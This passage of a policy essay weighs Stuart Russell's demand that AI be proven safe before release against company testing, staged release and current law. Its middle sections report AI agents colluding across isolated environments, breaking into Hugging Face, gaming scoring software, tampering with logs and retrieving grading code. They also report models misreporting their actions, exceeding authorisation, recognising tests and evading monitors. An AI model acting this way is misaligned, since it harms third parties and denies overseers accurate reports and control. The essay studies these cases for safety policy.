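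Russell told the meeting that the experts he has consulted on hardware, the internet and computer security are "reasonably optimistic". Signatures seem feasible, but somebody has to decide who may sign, and Russell wants to avoid giving any central authority that power. Proofs would remove the need for such an authority. But no one has a mathematical definition of helping to build a biological weapon, so a chip can't yet check a proof that software respects that red line. Chips already in use would also continue to run any software.

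Besides Chernobyl, Russell uses the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that the benefits of AI depend on its safety. He said that Boeing had bypassed certification to rush the aircraft to market, two crashes then killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion, and the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus. The FAA did certify the MAX, but it left much of the checking to Boeing. The case shows that unsafe products can ruin an industry's prospects, but also that requiring approval by law achieves little if the regulator relies on the company's word. Insurers, rather than lawmakers, set up Underwriters Laboratories, so the history of electricity supports Russell's case for liability better than his case for government approval.

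### From the Senate to state certification

In September 2023, within two months of Russell's testimony, Fortune (2023) described his proposal as a series of red lines that governments across the world would lay down. Two years later this became an international campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), published during the UN General Assembly, the campaign urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. According to *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article, Russell's centre at Berkeley was one of three organisers, and the first 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates. The call suggested several red lines, such as a ban on designing biological weapons, but left the choice to governments. In his endorsement on the campaign's website, Russell wrote that highly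 capable AI could be the most significant event in human history, and that world powers must "act decisively to ensure it is not the last".

A month later he signed a more radical statement, in which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers would do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, and Asia Times named Russell among the leading safety researchers on the list.

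This differs from proof before release in two ways. It covers development, which matters because a system could copy itself or break into other computers while its developer was still testing it. It also gives the public a veto, so a developer with a perfect proof of safety would still have to wait if most people did not want superintelligence. Russell told his Munich interviewer that the letter was meant to state what has to come first, not to demand a ban, though the practical effect is the same as a ban until those conditions are met.

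In October 2026 Russell returned to the subject of government approval. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of his interview with the technology publication The Information, says he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called for mandatory state certification before models reach the market. He compared models to passenger aircraft, which are not allowed to fly without long testing and a safety certificate. A slowdown would give researchers more time but would not by itself stop a company from releasing a system that nobody could show to be safe.

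In the same interview, which followed the scrapping of GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell said that people imagine a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, and that this kind of alignment is impossible. He had used the term "value alignment" since 2014 and now regretted it. If people's wants can't be fully written down, nobody can prove that a machine pursues them. A list of forbidden behaviours avoids that problem because it only has to define what the machine must not do.

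According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he told Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, in November that open-weight models could become powerful enough within a year to pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and use the models to create biological weapons. He again proposed a lock that manufacturers would build into chips. He also called for a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself, and admitted that this would be difficult to build. Certifying an open-weight model gives little assurance once someone has altered it, so his scheme increasingly depends on the chips.

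### Whether the companies had another choice

The weakest part of Russell's argument is his claim that AI companies cannot comply because of the technology they chose. The bird story is persuasive because everyone knows that aircraft with engines work. If birds had been the only way to carry passengers, the FAA's refusal would have meant no airlines until somebody invented another way.

Russell's alternatives to today's language models are not ready. The main one is the assistance game, his model of an AI that serves a person's preferences without being certain what they are. In 2024 he reported that such a system could work out what a player was building in the video game Minecraft and help with it. He also said that a replacement for ChatGPT was "still some distance away". In a footnote to his 2023 testimony, he conceded that the technology was far from ready to be a template that the law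 could require.

So the companies did not pass over a safe design that worked, but they did choose to sell systems they could not vouch for, and investors put nearly all their money into one approach. Russell could reply that a strict rule would make safer designs worth funding. Strict rules have had this effect before. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut some exhaust emissions by 90% within about five years. The industry said it could not be done, yet most new American cars of 1975 had catalytic converters. But inventors had been working on converters since the 1950s, and the government still had to postpone some deadlines.

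If no equivalent of the converter is close for AI, "so be it" means a ban on new general-purpose systems for as long as the research takes. Russell seems willing to accept that, given his call in June for a moratorium. He also thinks people could keep many of the benefits. He suggests, for example, a formal oracle, an AI whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a proof or calculation, so it can state only what follows from the information people gave it. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that such a system could be extremely useful. However, general-purpose models found those proofs, and nobody has shown that a formal oracle could have done the same.

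Russell doesn't need the claim about choice when the risk is extinction. A 10% risk means an average of 800 million deaths, about as many as the world has from all causes in 13 years. It would be reasonable to forbid the release of such a system even if its developer had never had an alternative. A risk of one in 1,000 means an average of eight million deaths, about as many as the world has in seven weeks. Someone who expected AI to cure major diseases, and who counted only people alive today, might accept that risk. The case for a ban therefore depends much more on how likely extinction is than on who is to blame for the lack of a safer design.

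For many smaller harms the claim is wrong, because developers can comply with the technology they have. They can test a chatbot to estimate how often it poses as a human, and lawmakers could limit that rate without waiting for a new kind of AI.

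## The developers' alternative: test, set limits and release in stages

The leading AI companies already test their models before release and have published rules for acting on the results. They disagree with Russell about what a developer has to show. They think a developer should look for specific dangers, add safeguards as a model becomes more capable, and let a few people use the model before everyone can. They do not think it has to prove in advance that the model is safe, because people discover some risks of a new technology only by using it.

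OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is good evidence for that last point. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update, but nobody had thought to test for flattery, so several more months of the same tests would not have helped.

Releasing a model in stages lets developers learn these lessons with less harm. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000. A company that starts with a million users will see about ten cases and can correct the fault before the model reaches a billion people, when it would have harmed 10,000. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra roughly this way in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in an access programme received it first and paying customers were due to get it within days, while only a small group of trusted testers got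 the most powerful hacking abilities. A few days is long enough to notice common faults but not rare ones, so the restriction on hacking probably did more for safety than the staggered release dates.

Past use also gives a developer better tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off partway and has the new model write the next reply. The conversations are a fair sample of what people ask, so the share of bad replies is a reasonable forecast of how the new model will behave after release. Models also seem less likely to suspect a test in these conversations, according to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*. But the method finds only fairly common problems that arise from what people already do with current models.

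Learning from use therefore suits harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. OpenAI partly accepts this, recognising in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that harms nobody has yet experienced may require significant safeguards in advance.

Developers still have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy work, objected in March 2025 to the company's new account of its staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported Brundage's view that the account made OpenAI more likely to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would reverse Russell's rule that AI should be shown to be safe before release.

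### From test to release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for handling the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework covers three kinds of AI ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold | What "High" requires |
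|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | The same, plus safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use |
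| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes it five times as fast for several months | Security controls only |

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each new frontier model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the score passes a mark set beforehand, experts may investigate further, for example with laboratory studies. When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees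 the decision.

A model can pass either because it is too weak to cause the harm or because it has safeguards that prevent it. Weakness is much easier to demonstrate, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. The best models have since become too capable for that argument, so the decision to release them now depends on whether their safeguards work.

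Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to a model's measured abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies companies had published by 2025. These commonly included schedules for testing, efforts to avoid underestimating a model's abilities, conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and plans to revise the policy periodically, but their approaches to managing risk differed.

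GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity. Contrary to what Brundage had feared, the company acted on this doubt and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

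Further tests settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Staff worried that it had seen the answers in training, so they built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and monitoring was meant to catch much of the rest. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released Astra two days later.

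OpenAI's commitment depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objected that OpenAI does not specify how sure it has to be, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. Russell's proposed limits, by contrast, are numerical, though they may be impossible to verify. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published eleven days after the company's August warning, still described the update as future work. OpenAI was therefore deciding whether this model had what a Critical model needs while still working out what that was.

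A company can also rewrite its own rules. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would no longer assess before release whether its models could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. OpenAI included manipulation again in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. However, it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

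The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is doing so, and remain more careful than the competitor. These conditions are sensible for a single company, but if several companies adopted them, the least careful one would influence the standards of all the others.

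### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to run ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and wanted it to handle harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had called off the release, and OpenAI later confirmed this to Reuters, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

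Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Pearl (2026) quotes the Journal's examples in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*. The model would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about which actions it had taken.

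It had also improved on what OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when it "hits friction". When an agent can't open a file, the cause may be a technical fault, which the user would like it to work around, or a deliberate restriction. If training rewards the agent for finishing the task, it may learn to work around both. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising violations during training, but they can penalise only the violations they detect.

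Both faults affect the argument for releasing a model with a dangerous ability, although neither is itself an ability of the kind OpenAI's thresholds measure. The framework lists claims that a developer might use to show that a capable model will not cause harm on its own. One is that the model reliably follows instructions, and another requires it to show very few signs of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra could probably hack as well as GPT-6 Astra. If so, releasing it required stronger evidence for these claims, but the tests had produced weaker evidence.

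OpenAI made the decision itself. Jain's reported remarks included no scores and no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company planned to keep the same underlying model for future versions of GPT-6 and work on the faults. Zvi Mowshowitz lists GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new models on 19 November, so the company released a successor within about seven weeks.

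Supporters of voluntary testing can reasonably call this a success. The tests found a problem before customers did, and the company gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson credits OpenAI for this and rejects the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

He still calls it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI got to make the decision. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind have an even stronger incentive to ignore a bad result. He also has doubts about OpenAI in particular, because it seemingly did not tell officials for weeks after its agents gained access to Australian government medical data in June. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

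The cancellation was also an easier decision than some that companies will face. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product, as Pearl points out, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a moral one to hold it back. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers loved but that was dangerous to other people. The GPT-6.1 Astra case doesn't show what OpenAI, or a competitor with less money, would do with such a model.

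### Models that recognise a test

Any system of tests, whoever runs it, relies on a model behaving roughly the same way in real use as it does in testing. This has become doubtful because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

The best early measurements come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. The researchers built 26 tests for covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, and trained two OpenAI models not to take such actions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the share of attempts in which the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. The researchers concluded that this awareness probably accounted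 for part of the improvement.

As a rough estimate, if every additional attempt in which a model mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action, awareness of being tested would explain about a sixth of o3's improvement and just over half of o4-mini's. The true share could be larger, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in a post about models' awareness of their situation, that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

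GPT-6 Astra is an example of how much the results of two sets of tests can differ. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test, agents faced hacking tasks that were extremely hard or impossible, and could cheat by attacking the systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol.

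On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own results. According to Jackson, it found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, used false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

Both results can be correct because the two organisations set different tasks. Test awareness also makes the results harder to compare. A model may behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real. Astra often seemed aware that the institute's scenarios were simulations, which might make its attacks less alarming. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, said that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets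 it had described as real. Even if a company finds that a model is its most aligned so far, other tests may give different results.

Developers have tried to get around the problem by reading the reasoning that models write before they act. If a model plans to deceive someone, the plan may appear there. OpenAI reported that this had become harder with Astra, which was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, it succeeded. When they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded monitors. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they show that it could deceive its developers, but they don't show that it tends to. Still, a safety test loses much of its value if the model can fail it on purpose without anyone noticing.

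The companies know this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's three main methods and where each falls short. The methods are fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Combining them helps, since a model that recognises a fixed test may still show bad behaviour over months of monitored work, though by then people are already using it.

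### The July break-in

The most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened before release, during testing meant to make release safe. In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, to measure its models' abilities when agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents communicated in a way nobody had approved, although OpenAI had isolated each one in its own environment. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept the results, and also tried to tamper with logs.

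noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives further figures from the report. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their apparent motive was to learn how the scoring software worked. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any safety argument that depends on such records. At least one agent refused to take part and described another's actions as malicious.

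Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of another incident, on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Where the reason is known, the agents mostly seem to have been trying to get a better score. They did damage without intending to harm people, so a safety argument that looks only for hostile intentions would miss this kind of risk.

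The break-in also contradicted the usual assumption that a model is safest before release. OpenAI tested its safeguards afterwards and concluded that those on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack. Customers therefore had a better-guarded system than the company's own researchers did. A developer measuring how well a model can hack has to let it try, so testing a dangerous ability is itself dangerous, and becomes more so as models improve.

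OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some training and much stricter isolation. For models at least as capable as Sol, it also required monitoring of all reward training and evaluations that involve tools. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November it was monitoring every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also accepted that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

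Outsiders can now see more of this work, but on OpenAI's terms. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI without payment and published a report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. A reader of the forum version criticised OpenAI for imposing extremely restrictive conditions on access and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes, required by law if necessary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a longer arrangement that began in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on site and a procedure for settling disputes.

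### Models kept inside the company

A duty to show that a system is safe before release would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Breaking into other computers is on Russell's list of red lines, but his proposal requires the developer to rule it out only before putting the system on the market. By then the model may have spent months in training, testing and daily use by thousands of employees. Staged release makes it even less clear when the duty would begin, since a law would have to specify whether giving a few trusted organisations access to a model counts as release.

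The most capable models may never reach the market. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Her more than two dozen sources described systems far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain even in internal tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, writes that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed.

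If Russell's rule applied only at release, it would push companies towards keeping models internal. Suppose a company has a model that is excellent at AI research but that it cannot show to be safe. If selling the model requires proof and using it internally does not, the company can use it to help build the next one. Customers would be safer from that model, but the public, governments and outside researchers would know less about what AI could do, and the next model might be harder to control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

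OpenAI's rules cover internal use unevenly. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI intends to release them. For models at the High level for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Astra has reached, the framework requires only security controls. The Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

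The obvious remedy is to require evidence at several earlier points, and OpenAI has started to do so. It made Astra pass an alignment test before employees could use it, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. On 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, though OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

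On that point OpenAI now asks for more than Russell's rule requires, because training comes long before release. The evidence would also have to be different, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer would need to show that its computers could contain whatever the training produced and that its monitors would detect any failure to contain it.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a company holding back by itself can fall behind its competitors. Russell says the heads of AI companies describe much the same problem to him in private. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the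 first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

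## The case against government approval, and what laws require now

The shared checks that OpenAI proposed in November would rest on an agreement among developers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new government agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Russell sees a pattern in which technology companies call for regulation in public while their lobbyists work to "eviscerate the European AI Act", according to Stellar Moments. But the companies' self-interest doesn't make their argument wrong, and people with nothing to sell also oppose the rule Russell wants.

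### Delay and the advantage of size

While a regulator reviews a product, the people it would have helped go without it. The investor Marc Andreessen took this argument furthest in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Delaying the release of an AI system can do a lot of harm. About 62 million people die each year. If a system would prevent 1% of those deaths and a review delayed it by six months, about 310,000 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. A one-in-26,000 risk of human extinction amounts to the same number of deaths on average. The heads of AI companies talk about risks thousands of times larger, so a six-month review would be justified if it had even a small chance of catching one. It would not be justified for a system whose worst fault was flattering its users. Andreessen's argument is therefore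 a strong one against reviewing every AI product, but not against reviewing only the few that might be catastrophic.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen also warned that large AI companies would welcome rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow, and would end up as a government-protected cartel. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before the US Congress, sorts developers into tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the lightest duties would fall on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator.

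Such exemptions become riskier as AI takes less computing power to build. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, as they did until 2023, then in 27 months a company could build the equal of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with a tenth as many, and it would have no duties under the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

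### The race with China

Altman's second argument has had more influence in Washington. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes these as concerns about American competitiveness. The argument is that if American companies have to wait and Chinese ones do not, the world will still get the same dangerous systems, but a rival of the United States will control them.

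Russell's reply that China already regulates AI strictly is about right for the release of chatbots. Under China's Interim Measures of 2023, a company that offers the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, it cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. A technical standard for the tests requires the company to have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In one check, staff read the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

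But the listed risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and people's rights, rather than epidemics or loss of control. A test that allows one bad answer in ten is far easier to meet than the limits Russell wants, such as one failure a month. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can train a model of any ability and use it internally.

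China's regulator has accepted hundreds of services under these rules, which is good evidence that an AI industry can survive an approval requirement. But that record is little help in judging whether an industry could survive Russell's version, and it does little to reassure someone who fears what a rival might build in private.

A company with a six-month lead that spends 30 days in review keeps most of its lead, so the race is not a serious objection to a month-long review. Russell's rule has no time limit and could ban a system indefinitely, because the developer must show that it is safe before releasing it. Without an international agreement, the race is a serious objection to such a ban, since countries, like the company heads he describes, cannot disarm alone. For the most dangerous systems, his rule therefore needs something like the agreement he also campaigns for.

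### What a regulator would certify

A regulator that approves a medicine knows what patients will take it for, but a language model has no fixed use. In their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an answer does harm therefore often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a scammer can ask for an ordinary-looking business email and add the malicious link later. No test of the model alone would reveal the crime, and a model that refused to write such emails would be useless to honest businesses.

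Russell's red lines are partly a response to this difficulty, and they work best for actions the system takes itself. If a model escapes its developer's computers and copies itself elsewhere, the developer does not need to know what a user intended. The objection still holds for advice about chemistry or computer security.

Regulators also lack the tests they would need. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The institute said the blueprint's list of obligations is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Russell would say that a missing test is a reason to withhold the product. But if a legislature requires developers to show that their products are safe before anyone has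 developed the tests, the law will become either a ban or a paperwork exercise, and legislators should know which before they vote.

Russell likes to compare the rules for AI with those for sandwiches, and the sandwich rules suggest a way around part of the problem. In California, a restaurant needs a health permit before it can open. Officials review the plans for a new kitchen, and inspectors return later and can close the restaurant immediately if they find an imminent danger. A company needs no permit to release an advanced AI model there. Russell's 2023 claim that sandwiches were more heavily regulated than AI was true at the time, and it is still true about permits.

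However, food inspectors approve the kitchen, not each sandwich. A similar rule for AI would license developers on conditions such as secure computers, constant monitoring and competent staff. Regulators would not have to foresee every use of a model, and the licence would also cover models the company never releases. But licensing would give much less assurance about the safety of any particular model than Russell wants.

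### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose a broader alternative, which is to strengthen society's defences wherever AI might do harm. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and institutions had to adapt. They think restricting models will eventually fail because more and more people can build capable ones. Until then, they argue, restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw or theft affects everyone, and keep good tools from the people who defend computer systems.

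Email filters and banks' payment checks would therefore defend against AI-written scams, and screening by companies that make DNA to order would help defend against engineered viruses. *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025) summarises a podcast episode in which Kapoor also recommended preparing for cyberattacks, protecting the unemployed and giving more people access to AI tools.

Open-weight models are the strongest argument for this approach. A government can refuse permission to a company within its borders, but not to a foreign developer that publishes a model. Russell's proposed lock on chips would come too late for models people have already downloaded, and better defences are the only remedy for those.

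Kapoor told Singh that current systems are not technically on track to reach general intelligence, which is close to Russell's forecast. He disagrees with Russell on policy because he thinks even a very capable system has real power only if people and institutions give it some, which leaves them time to respond.

The July break-in at Hugging Face counts against that view. OpenAI's agents gained power over the company's systems by finding weaknesses, not because the company or its users had given it to them, and the attack went on for roughly two and a half days. But good defences can contain an attack that nobody prevented, and the damage here was limited. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that customers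 use.

Defenses also take time to build. An AI agent may find a flaw in hours, while a hospital may need months to update the equipment that has it. Some harms are hard to prepare for at all, because nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet.

Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is compatible with approval, since a government can both pay for better security and review dangerous models. But defenders want the best models early so they can find flaws before attackers do, and a review keeps those models from them. A developer can reduce this conflict by giving trusted defenders access first, as OpenAI did with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

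### What the law requires before release

As of early December 2026, only China, among the jurisdictions below, requires a developer to wait for an official's decision before releasing a general-purpose AI service.

| Rules | Status | Must the developer disclose? | Must it assess the risk? | Does it need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | No |
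| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, if it is a large developer, by its own published method | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | Yes, by its own published method | No |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, by a standard test | In practice, for services to the public |
| US federal government | Voluntary framework | Only if it chooses | Only if it chooses | Not normally |

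The EU AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

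OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories send the Commission a report on each such model around the time of release, and promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by their own definition. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can have a model withdrawn, but the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's decision before release. The Act is stricter about some uses of AI. For example, a company selling software that screens job applicants has to show that the software meets the rules before putting it on the market, though the company usually does the check itself.

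SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must send the state reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not set a limit on how much risk a framework can accept, so a company could comply by announcing a high tolerance for risk and sticking to it.

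New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced this ban with duties much like California's. New York will still require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

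### The federal government's position

No federal AI statute requires a developer to do anything before releasing a model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order that Trump eventually signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models, and expressly says it is not intended to create a licensing or preclearance scheme. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access when planning a release, and adds that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for stronger oversight.

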